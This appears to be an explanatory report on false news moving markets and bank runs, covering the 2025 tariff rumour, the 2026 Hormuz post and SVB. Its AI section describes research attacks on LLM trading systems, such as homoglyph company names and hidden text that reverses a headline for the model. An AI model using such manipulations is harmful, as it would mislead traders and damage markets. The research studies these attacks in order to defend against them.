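| 10:18 | CNBC has put the claim in an on-screen banner, and the S&P 500 has gained $2.4 trillion in ten minutes | Wealth Professional |
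| 10:20 | Reuters publishes the claim, citing CNBC | Wealth Professional |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary calls it "fake news" | Czopek |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies it | Czopek |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost $2.5 trillion | Wealth Professional |

The index had opened 4.7% down, was briefly up 3.4%, and ended the day 0.2% lower.

Prices began rising two minutes before the first known post. Hammer Capital later said it had only repeated a headline that trading desks were circulating from 10:09, and nobody has established who wrote that headline. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the Wall Street Journal that the headline was missing from the main news wires, but that a 4.5% jump in the market made it seem reliable. CNBC mentioned the headline to explain the same jump. A CNBC employee wrongly believed the claim had been confirmed and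 added it to the channel's banner, and Reuters then relied on CNBC. By 10:20 a trader could find the claim in half a dozen places, but they all repeated one unsourced line or relied on a price rise that the line had probably caused.

Hammer Capital also had one of X's paid blue checkmarks, as did dozens of other accounts that reshared the claim, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). The European Commission found these checkmarks deceptive when it fined X eight months later.

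On 9 April Trump announced a 90-day delay to some of the tariffs for every country except China, almost exactly what the 7 April headline had described. The headline was still false, because Hassett had not said this. But anybody who bought shares on the false report and ignored the denial had made a profit two days later, which gave traders a reason to doubt the next denial.

### A naval escort that never happened

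The false report of 10 March 2026 came from a government minister's account. The war with Iran was ten days old, and tankers had almost stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 9 March, crude oil rose to nearly $120 a barrel, then fell sharply after Trump suggested the war might end soon.

Early on Tuesday afternoon, Washington time, Energy Secretary Chris Wright's X account posted that the US Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait. West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main American crude, fell as low as $76.73, according to Financial News (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* that one fund tied to oil futures (contracts to buy or sell oil at a set price on a later date) lost $84 million in market value in ten minutes. The Independent, citing the Wall Street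 Journal, reported that the post stayed up for roughly ten minutes, while investingLive (2026) reported about 25.

At 1:40 p.m., WTI was around $81 (Argus Media, *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower*, 2026). Five minutes later, *Crude Sinks To $79 As US Navy Escorts Oil Tanker* (Cingari, 2026) still reported the escort as fact. By 3:01 p.m., the White House press secretary had denied it on the record (Bloomberg, *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post*, 2026). The Energy Department said its staff had put the wrong caption on a video. Two days later, Wright took "full ownership" of the mistake and promised to review the department's posts himself (Bloomberg, *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post*, 2026).

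The 19% fall in the oil price that many reports linked to the post was measured from Monday's settlement price of $94.77 to Tuesday's low. Oil was already falling on Tuesday before the post, after the G7 countries asked the International Energy Agency to prepare for a possible release of emergency stocks, according to Bloomberg's *Oil drops 12% as uncertainty surrounds Strait of Hormuz tanker traffic* (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that WTI settled at $83.45, so it had recovered $6.72 of the $18.04 fall. If the denial reversed the whole effect of the post, and nothing else moved the price that afternoon, the post caused a little over a third of the fall. Two days later WTI was back at about $91, according to S&P Global.

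AFP's *White House says US Navy has not escorted tanker* (2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards called Wright's claim a "pure falsehood". They were right, but few traders would have believed the Guards, who were at war with the United States, rather than the American energy secretary.

None of the three false reports required AI to produce. The first came from a hacked account, the second from a distorted quotation and the third from a wrong caption. Each had a source that traders had some reason to trust, and a subject on which a true report would have been worth a lot of money.

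### Why prices move before anyone checks

A news-reading trading program receives headlines and posts, picks out names and words such as "explosion", estimates whether the news is good or bad for a share or commodity, and sends an order. This can take less than a second. The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation that linked the 2013 plunge to this kind of software. A simple version responds to the words and cannot check whether they are true.

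People also have good reasons to trade before they know whether a report is true. Suppose oil costs $90 a barrel and a report says that tankers are moving again. If the report is true, the price will fall to $80, and if it is false, the price will stay at $90. A trader who thinks the report has a 60% chance of being true should value a barrel at 0.6 × $80 + 0.4 × $90, or $84, and sell at any price above that. The price can therefore drop by $6 even if every trader has serious doubts, and return to $90 after a denial. Bank depositors face a similar choice when they hear a rumour, because checking it takes time and those who withdraw their money first lose the least.

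The size of the move also depends on the order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at each price. If there are offers to buy 300 contracts at $90, a fund can sell 300 contracts without moving the price. When the news is alarming, dealers withdraw most of their offers, and there may be only 50 at $90, 50 at $89 and so on. The same sale then uses up every offer down to $85, and other programs may respond to the $5 drop by selling too. Traders were already nervous when the 2025 and 2026 reports appeared. A 60-day measure of swings in the WTI price was at its highest since September 2022, according to Bloomberg.

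Exchanges use trading halts to interrupt this kind of spiral. American stock exchanges stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. The fall in 2013 was far too small to trigger a halt, and the rule doesn't cover rises, so it could not have stopped the rally in 2025. Even a 15-minute halt that began with Hammer Capital's post would have ended at 10:26, seven minutes before the first denial.

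### What the trillions measure

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its total number of shares, most of which don't trade on a given day. Suppose a company that owns the grain port has 500 million shares worth $20 each. A false report that the port has reopened lifts the price to $21 for ten minutes. In that time, 2 million shares trade at an average of $20.60, and the price returns to $20 after the denial.

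| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rise and fall in market value | 500 million × $1.00 | $500 million |
| Loss to people who bought during the ten minutes | 2 million × $0.60 | $1.2 million |
| Gain to people who sold to them | 2 million × $0.60 | $1.2 million |

The swing in market value is more than 400 times the loss. One group of traders lost $1.2 million to another, and the owners of the other 498 million shares neither gained nor lost. The $2.4 trillion of April 2025 was also a swing in market value, as was the oil fund's $84 million, although Roytburg's article describes the $84 million as a cost to oil markets.

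Some of the people who trade in those minutes have no choice. An investor may have a standing order to sell if the price falls to a certain level. In 2013, such an order could have sold shares at the bottom of a dip that lasted minutes. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price jumps, the broker may demand more collateral or force the short seller to buy the shares back immediately, and that buying pushes the price higher. Traders call this a squeeze, and Hammer Capital's post predicted the "Mother of all squeezes".

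Someone who plants a false report can trade in advance and take the profit before anyone publishes a correction. There is no public evidence that anyone planted the 2025 rumour to trade on it, but this is hard to rule out because the rumour's origin is unknown.

### Traders learn to discount a source

Wright's post was one of many official statements about the war that moved the price of oil. *Oil markets are tuning out Trump's "truths"* (Davis and Geman, Axios, 2026) tracked 269 of Trump's Truth Social posts about Iran or the strait between 28 February and 19 August 2026. Oil futures prices moved by an average of 0.73% in the five minutes after a post, compared with a usual 0.2% from one five-minute period to the next. These reactions shrank over the months.

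The comparison probably overstates the effect of the posts. When a post appeared while the market was closed, Davis and Geman compared the last five minutes before the close with the first five after the next opening, so the change they measured also includes the effect of any other news from that night or weekend. Trump may also have posted most about the war when there was real news about it. Neither problem obviously explains why the reactions got smaller.

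Ben Cahill, an oil analyst at the Atlantic Council, told Axios that traders overreacted in the first weeks because they had so little other information. Later they began to ignore the posts, because many of Trump's claims had "zero correlation" with how much oil was leaving the strait. Traders could check the claims against ship-tracking data, which did not come from the White House. By 10 March, AFP had used such data to count just over 20 commercial vessels crossing since 2 March, compared with an average of 138 a day before the war. The counts were incomplete because some ships switched off their transponders.

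Unlike Chen and Yang's students, oil traders need no extra payment to look for better information, because they earn their living by finding out whether a claim is true. Even so, Cahill thinks the White House managed to talk down the price of oil for the first couple of months, which is a long time for an importer who has to buy fuel every week. Traders who have stopped listening to the White House may also react too slowly to a true announcement.

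### Selling a head start

Truth Social charges financial firms up to $1.2 million a year for a feed that gives them a split-second advantage on new posts, Davis and Geman report. Protos' *Did insiders short oil before Trump backed down on Iran?* puts the price at $60,000 to $100,000 a month and says the feed delivers Trump's posts early and caters to high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. The service faces a legal challenge.

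A rough calculation shows why firms would pay. A thousand WTI contracts cover a million barrels, worth $90 million at $90 a barrel. A 0.73% move on that position is worth $657,000, more than half of the highest annual fee. A real customer would capture only part of the move, and would lose money whenever its program predicted the wrong direction.

Buyers of the feed see each post an instant before everyone else, so they can trade at the old price with people who have not seen it yet. Everyone gets the same words, and the posts don't have to be false for this to work. Only the company can sell this early access, which is valuable only because the author is a president whose decisions move markets. As with the angry posts that a feed algorithm promotes, the business gains when the posts cause bigger reactions, whether or not they are accurate.

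Knowing about an announcement minutes or hours ahead would be worth far more than knowing a split second ahead. At 6:49 a.m. on 23 March 2026, traders placed huge bets within two minutes that oil would fall and shares would rise, according to The New Republic's *Trump Official Tries to Kill Report on Perfectly Timed Oil Trades*. About 15 minutes later, Trump backed away from a threat to strike Iranian power plants. Protos reports that the traders sold more than 6 million barrels of oil and that Brent, the international benchmark, then fell by as much as 14%. Hours before a ceasefire in April, investors placed a similar bet of about $950 million.

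In mid-April the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, was examining both sets of trades, according to a Reuters source in CNA's *US probes suspicious oil trades made before Trump Iran pivots, source says*. Bloomberg later reported, citing unnamed sources, that an adviser to the CFTC's chairman had told staff to withdraw their request for an insider-trading investigation into the March trades. Tim Skirrow of the consultancy Energy Aspects said somebody had either been very lucky or known something, but nobody has shown publicly that the traders had inside information.

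### What AI changes

Most simply, AI can supply fake evidence for a false claim. In April 2025, CNBC's presenters kept saying they had no source. A cloned recording of Hassett's voice might have ended their search too early, and a generated picture of a destroyer beside a tanker could have kept the Hormuz story going after the post disappeared. Hilotin's *When fake news meets oil markets* reports that some videos of supposed missile strikes during the Middle East conflict reached millions of views before fact-checkers found that the footage was unrelated or digitally altered. The article also promotes verification software, which one of the companies it features sells.

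The best-known market fake of this type so far had a smaller effect than the human errors. In May 2023 a probably AI-generated photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and the S&P 500 fell by roughly 0.3% before recovering. Local officials could deny the explosion quickly because there was no smoke. An invented event at sea, or an invented private remark by an official, would take longer to disprove. But AI can also speed up checking. A newsroom could have used a language model to compare the tariff headline with a transcript of Hassett's interview in seconds, and found that he had not said what the headline claimed.

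Language models are also starting to trade, or at least to read the news that trading programs act on. They should handle some false reports better than a program that reacts to the word "explosion", because they can use context and check whether other sources report the story. But they can also be misled by changes to a headline that a person would not see. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov built a simulated trading system that combined a price forecast with a language model's reading of headlines, then altered the headlines on a single day. In some, they replaced letters in a company's name with lookalike characters from other alphabets, so that the model failed to connect the news with the company's stock. In others, they hid extra text that reversed the headline's meaning for the model.

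In a 14-month simulation, one day of altered headlines cut the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. The simulation used past prices, which the system's own trades could not affect. It still shows that a fake headline can work without deceiving any human, unlike in all three real episodes. A person who checked the headline to find out why the program had sold would see nothing wrong with it.

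*TradeTrap* (2025) tested agents that manage a portfolio over many steps by interfering with one part at a time, including the market information they received. A small disturbance could spread through later decisions until an agent had put far too much money into a few stocks and suffered large losses. A human trader misled by a false headline would probably reconsider 20 minutes later, but an agent that has stored the report in its memory might go on treating it as fact.

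If many firms use the same few models, they may make the same mistake at the same time. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the world's largest economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of common models and data could make firms' trading more alike, and that generative AI could increase disinformation in financial markets. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but possibly more volatile under stress, and suggested that authorities review their trading halts and collateral rules.

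The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee agreed in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make them more likely, without anyone intending this.

All three bodies were describing what could happen. Trading programs already moved together in 2013, when none of them used a modern language model, and it is unclear whether the new ones will be more alike or less. Firms give their models different instructions, data and risk limits, which should make their reactions more varied. But a handful of companies supply most of the models that businesses use, and a fake that exploits a flaw in one model would affect every firm that uses it, whatever instructions the firm has given.

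### Two campaigns against exporters

Exporters face a slower kind of attack, aimed at a company's reputation with its neighbours or customers. In June 2022 the American security company Mandiant reported that Dragonbridge, its name for a network of fake accounts that promoted the Chinese government's interests, had begun to target companies that mine and process rare earths. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets in electric motors and weapons, and China dominates their processing. Some accounts posed as Texans who feared pollution from a plant that the Australian company Lynas planned to build in their state. Others criticised USA Rare Earth and the Canadian company Appia.

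Mandiant found that the posts received little attention from real people. It did not measure sales, but there was little to measure because the Texas plant did not exist yet. The realistic danger was that enough residents would come to oppose the plant to delay it. The campaign was cleverer in targeting worried locals than in writing its posts, which did not sound convincingly Texan, a weakness that a language model could now fix.

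The second campaign concerned the Rafale, a French fighter made by Dassault. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days, and Pakistan said that its Chinese-made jets had shot down several Indian Rafales. In its annual report that November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accused China of using fake accounts to spread AI-generated pictures of supposed wreckage. It said China aimed to hinder sales of the Rafale in favour of its own J-35. It also said that Chinese embassy officials had persuaded Indonesia to halt a purchase of Rafales already under way. China rejected the accusations.

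The only specific lost sale alleged in either case is Indonesia's, and the evidence for it is weak. Indonesia had 42 Rafales on order and received the first three in January 2026, so it did not abandon the existing contract, though it may have put off buying more. If it did, the fake pictures are only one possible reason. The head of the French air force said he had seen evidence that India lost one Rafale in the fighting, and a buyer might hesitate because of that, the price, or what Chinese diplomats said in private.

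Other customers were not put off. On 17 November 2025, the day before the commission published its report, Ukraine signed a letter of intent, which is not an order, to buy up to 100 Rafales. A government that buys fighters spends years on the decision and can question pilots, engineers and the Indian air force, whereas an oil trader who read Wright's post had a few seconds to decide.

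## The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, two days after it announced a loss. The alarm about SVB was mostly true, but even a false rumour can do more lasting damage to a bank than to a share price. Share and oil prices recovered within hours or days of the false headlines, while a bank that has lost its deposits may never get them back.

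### Two days in March

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when technology start-ups were raising money from venture capital funds and depositing it there. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* describes how the bank put much of this money into long-term, government-backed mortgage bonds. The bonds carried little risk of default, but their market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. Meanwhile, the start-ups raised less new money and spent what they had, so deposits shrank.

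On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling new shares. On the same day Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency firms, said it would close.

SVB's customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, according to a regulatory filing cited in *$42 billion in one day* (Weinstein, 2023). Greg Becker, who ran SVB at the time, later said the withdrawals took ten hours. He named the run on Washington Mutual as the previous record. Customers withdrew $19 billion from that bank over 16 days in 2008, according to The Daily Upside's *Ex-SVB Bank Chief*.

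SVB tried to borrow more money overnight. By Friday morning customers had signalled that they would withdraw another $100 billion, Michigan Public reported from a Senate hearing. Together with the money they had already withdrawn, that came to about two thirds of the bank's assets. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

Signature Bank also suffered a run and failed. On Sunday 12 March the government guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including amounts above the $250,000 that American deposit insurance normally covers. A third bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May.

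### A mostly accurate alarm

SVB's customers had good reason to worry. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41% at other large American banks. SVB's bonds had also fallen in value, leaving it with large unrealised losses, which it did not have to count until it sold the bonds.

SVB held about $91 billion of bonds that it intended to keep until they matured. Their average duration, a measure of how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates, was 6.2 years, so they lost about 6.2% of their value for each percentage point that rates rose. That was roughly $5.6 billion, more than twice what SVB hoped to raise from new shares. The bank would get its money back if it held the bonds to maturity, but it could do that only if depositors left their money in the bank for years.

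All of this was in the bank's public accounts, yet on 1 March only one of the 24 share analysts who covered SVB recommended selling. Social media therefore helped spread accurate information that most professionals had failed to act on. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. Becker said customers had wrongly lumped SVB in with Silvergate. That confusion may have made them more nervous, but it didn't cause the bank's losses.

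### How a sound bank can fail

Depositors can also destroy a bank that has made no bad loans. The standard explanation is a model that the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983. Banks let people withdraw money at any time but lend most of it out for years. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) explains that depositors may run, whatever the state of the bank's loans, because they fear that others will empty it first.

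Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each. It has $20 in cash and $80 in loans. Each dollar of loans will bring in $1.10 at maturity, but only $0.70 if the bank has to sell early. If nobody withdraws early, the bank ends up with $20 + $88 = $108, which is more than it owes, so it is sound.

Now suppose 34 people want their money early. The bank pays 20 of them in cash and sells $20 of loans for $14 to pay the other 14. Its remaining $60 of loans later brings in $66, exactly enough for the 66 people who waited. If any more people withdraw early, those who wait lose money.

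| People who withdraw early | Loans sold early | Loans kept | Money from loans at maturity | Each person who waited gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0 | $80 | $88 | $1.00 |
| 34 | $20 | $60 | $66 | $1.00 |
| 50 | $42.90 | $37.10 | $40.90 | $0.82 |
| 70 | $71.40 | $8.60 | $9.40 | $0.31 |
| 76 | $80 | $0 | $0 | Nothing |

If all 100 people rush to the bank, it can raise only $76, and the last 24 in the queue get nothing.

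The best choice therefore depends on what other people do. If few people leave, the bank can pay interest to those who wait, so someone who expects this does better to stay. Someone who expects more than 34 people to leave should leave too, even if they know every loan is good. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it. A false rumour can therefore cause a run even if nobody believes it, as long as people think others will.

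Real withdrawals usually have both causes. Gam and colleagues cite a study of a large Greek bank that attributed two thirds of withdrawals to the bank's worsening condition and the rest to changed expectations about what other depositors would do.

### Why a correction can come too late

Suppose a false rumour that the bank's largest borrower has gone bankrupt makes 76 people withdraw their money. The borrower denies the rumour the next day, and everybody believes the denial. But by then the bank has sold all its loans for $56, when they would have brought in $88. The other 24 depositors have lost their savings, and the bank has no assets left that could recover in value.

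By contrast, a company that owns a port still owns it after a false headline about the company, so its share price can recover once buyers learn the truth.

Part of the bank's $32 loss may be a transfer to whoever bought the loans at a discount and will later collect the full amount. But if the bank can't find a buyer and demands early repayment, a borrower may have to abandon a half-built grain warehouse, and then the money is lost rather than transferred to someone else.

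Some evidence suggests that lost deposits have lasting effects. *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Crisis of 2023* (Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, 2024) used confidential weekly data on American banks and found that those that lost the most deposits in early 2023 did not get the money back and reduced their lending over the following months. An importer who relied on one of these banks for credit could have suffered without ever having had an account at SVB. However, these banks lost deposits after a largely accurate alarm, and depositors might return sooner after a false rumour.

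### What Twitter added

Patrick McHenry, who chaired the financial services committee of the US House of Representatives, called SVB's collapse "the first Twitter fueled bank run". Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, using about 5.4 million tweets about American banks from January 2020 to March 2023. They had no hourly data on withdrawals, so they used falls in banks' share prices to measure how severe the run was.

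One study compared banks that people had tweeted about a lot before the run with banks that had received less attention. It counted only earlier tweets because people also tweet about a bank after its shares have fallen. During the run, the heavily tweeted banks lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value. The effect was stronger for banks that already had the usual weaknesses, such as many uninsured deposits, and these banks also lost more deposits over the quarter.

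The timing of tweets on 9 March is consistent with Twitter helping to spread the alarm. Tweets with SVB's stock symbol, mostly from investors, began to increase at about 9 a.m., and general talk about the bank followed about two and a half hours later (Cookson and Schiller, 2023, *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*). Start-up founders and others in their circle then joined in, some openly discussing withdrawals. Cookson and Schiller also found clear cases of misinformation among the tweets.

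But Cookson and colleagues counted only 6,528 tweets about running from SVB between 8 and 13 March, very few for a run on this scale. Many of the bank's customers had the same venture capital investors, and Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told the Senate in *Bank Oversight* (Barr, 2023) that "they essentially acted together". The Twitter data would not show a phone call from an investor to the companies in its fund. Cookson and colleagues' study supports the claim that Twitter made the run worse, but it can't show that SVB would have survived without Twitter.

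Gam and colleagues looked for the same effect in calmer years, from 2009 to 2022. They studied non-core deposits, mainly large fixed-term deposits and money that brokers place with banks. When a bank's profits fell, it tended to lose these deposits. This response was 74% stronger at the third of banks that received the most tweets than at the third that received the fewest. It was 41% stronger at the middle third, but that difference largely disappeared when they controlled for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. Twitter attention did not make customers withdraw core deposits, such as ordinary current accounts, faster after poor results.

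Banks that people tweet about may differ from other banks in many ways, so Gam and colleagues studied what happened after Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in November 2017. Banks that had received little attention then got about 38% more tweets relative to the others, and their non-core deposits became more than twice as sensitive to poor results. This is better evidence that attention itself matters, although other changes could have affected the same banks around that time.

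Both studies found that attention mattered more than the tone of the tweets. Cookson and colleagues found that attention amplified the risk of a run, especially when people reposted the tweets widely, while negative tweets did not. In the calmer years, negative tweets had some effect, but attention had about three times as much. This fits the Diamond and Dybvig model, in which depositors watch one another as well as the bank. A fake account that posts "is everyone else moving their payroll?" might therefore do more harm than one that invents a scandal.

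### A test of AI-made rumours

In February 2025 Say No to Disinfo, a British research company, and Fenimore Harper, a communications firm, published a test of how people respond to AI-made rumours about a bank. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports that generative AI can write fake news stories claiming that customers' money isn't safe, or produce memes that joke about a bank's security problems, and that paid advertisements can spread them.

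The firms polled 500 people in the UK. After seeing the false material, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. The firms estimated that 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to move their money, and that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

People in a poll only have to say what they might do. Moving a main account means changing salary payments and bills, and many people who intend to do it probably never do. The 60.8% is also a simple share of respondents, whereas the chatbot experiments measured differences from a control group. A communications firm could also gain business if banks worry about rumours.

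The cost estimate depends heavily on how many people act. If £10 pays for 1,000 views and 405 people move £1 million between them, each moves about £2,500. If only one in 50 of those 405 people actually moved their money, £10 would move about £20,000. Moving £1 billion would then cost £500,000, which is still cheap, but it would take 50 million views, giving the bank and the advertising platform plenty of time to notice.

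The poll may also have surveyed the wrong people. In May 2026, staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, published a day-by-day study of withdrawals at SVB, Signature and First Republic (FDIC, 2026). According to Banking Dive, depositors with no more than the insured $250,000 "generally did not run", while the largest depositors were much more likely to run than other uninsured ones. Most people in a poll of the general public have far less at stake than a company with millions in one account.

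Someone who wanted to start a run like SVB's would do better to target a few hundred finance directors. They would need to reach far fewer people, and language models could write each director a different message that seemed to come from a colleague or an investor. But finance directors can check such messages by phoning the bank or their investors, and there is little evidence in the 2025 poll about how they would react. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classifies the test as a hazard rather than an incident because no run took place.

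### Brakes on a run

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the government promises each of the 100 depositors in the example $1 whatever happens, nobody gains by withdrawing early. The FDIC's findings suggest that this works in practice. Insurance did little to prevent the run on SVB because so few of the bank's deposits were insured.

Governments can extend the insurance during a crisis, as the American government did on 12 March. Withdrawals from banks outside the largest 25 slowed in the following week and stabilised the week after, according to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The GAO added that nobody knows what would have happened without the guarantee. It also warned that banks and depositors may take bigger risks if they expect a rescue, a problem known as moral hazard.

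Central bank lending lets a bank pay depositors without selling assets. If the central bank in the example lends $80 against the $80 of loans, the bank can pay all 100 depositors and repay the central bank from the $88 it collects later, as long as the interest is no more than $8. SVB did not have enough collateral (assets to pledge for a loan) to borrow what it needed in time. After it failed, the Federal Reserve set up a temporary programme that lent against government-backed bonds at face value for up to a year, even if their market price was lower. Such lending protects sound banks from a panic, but it can also keep badly run ones going.

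A limit on withdrawals can stop a run too. If the bank in the example stops paying after the 34th person, everyone who waits will get their dollar, so there is no reason to rush. But the 35th person may need the money to pay wages, as many of SVB's customers did when the bank closed. People who expect a limit may also hurry to withdraw before it takes effect.

If the rumour is false, an official denial is cheaper than any of these. The first denial of the false tariff headline in April 2025 came 22 minutes after the first known post on X. At the speed of the run on SVB, depositors would withdraw about $1.5 billion in that time, which a bank of SVB's size could survive. Getting people to believe the denial is harder, and depositors who believe it may still withdraw their money if they think others don't. Both Twitter studies suggest that attention to a bank matters more than tone, so a widely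 publicised denial of an obscure rumour might make things worse. A denial backed by a guarantee or a central bank loan is more convincing, because depositors don't have to guess what everyone else will do.

Deposit insurance and central bank loans work the same way whether a person or a machine started the rumour, so banking supervisors have not had to wait for evidence about AI to prepare for rumours started by AI. Barr told the Senate in 2023 that the Federal Reserve was studying the run's lessons about social media and customers' behaviour. Cyprus Mail reported in 2025 that regulators were increasingly worried that social media could fuel runs, and the Financial Stability Board's warning about generative AI and disinformation applies to banks as well as markets. The British firms want banks to monitor social media for disinformation that could affect their customers. The FDIC's study could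 influence the debate in Congress about changing deposit insurance, according to American Banker's *FDIC*.

### Which banks are still exposed

The banks most at risk have large uninsured deposits, assets they can't sell quickly without a loss, and customers who know one another. Gam and colleagues found that Twitter attention mainly affected banks that relied heavily on non-core deposits, and that the effect was stronger at those with few liquid assets. A rumour that endangers one bank could therefore be harmless at another.

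In the United States, small and regional banks are more exposed to runs than the largest ones. In the most stressful weeks of 2023, depositors moved money to large banks even though those banks had not raised their interest rates. Caglio and colleagues found that this held after accounting for differences in uninsured deposits and unrealised losses. A rumour about one regional bank can therefore lead depositors to withdraw money from similar banks. Graham, a consultant to the banking industry, argues in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs* that regulators still push banks towards some of the least stable kinds of funding. He wants the FDIC to release the data behind its study so that others can check which deposits left.

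The model also suggests in which countries a run would be hardest to stop. Deposit insurance is little help if the limit is very low or people doubt that the government can pay. A central bank can create its own currency without limit, but if many deposits are in dollars, it can lend only the dollars it has or can borrow. And where officials have often lied about the economy, people may take a truthful denial as confirmation.
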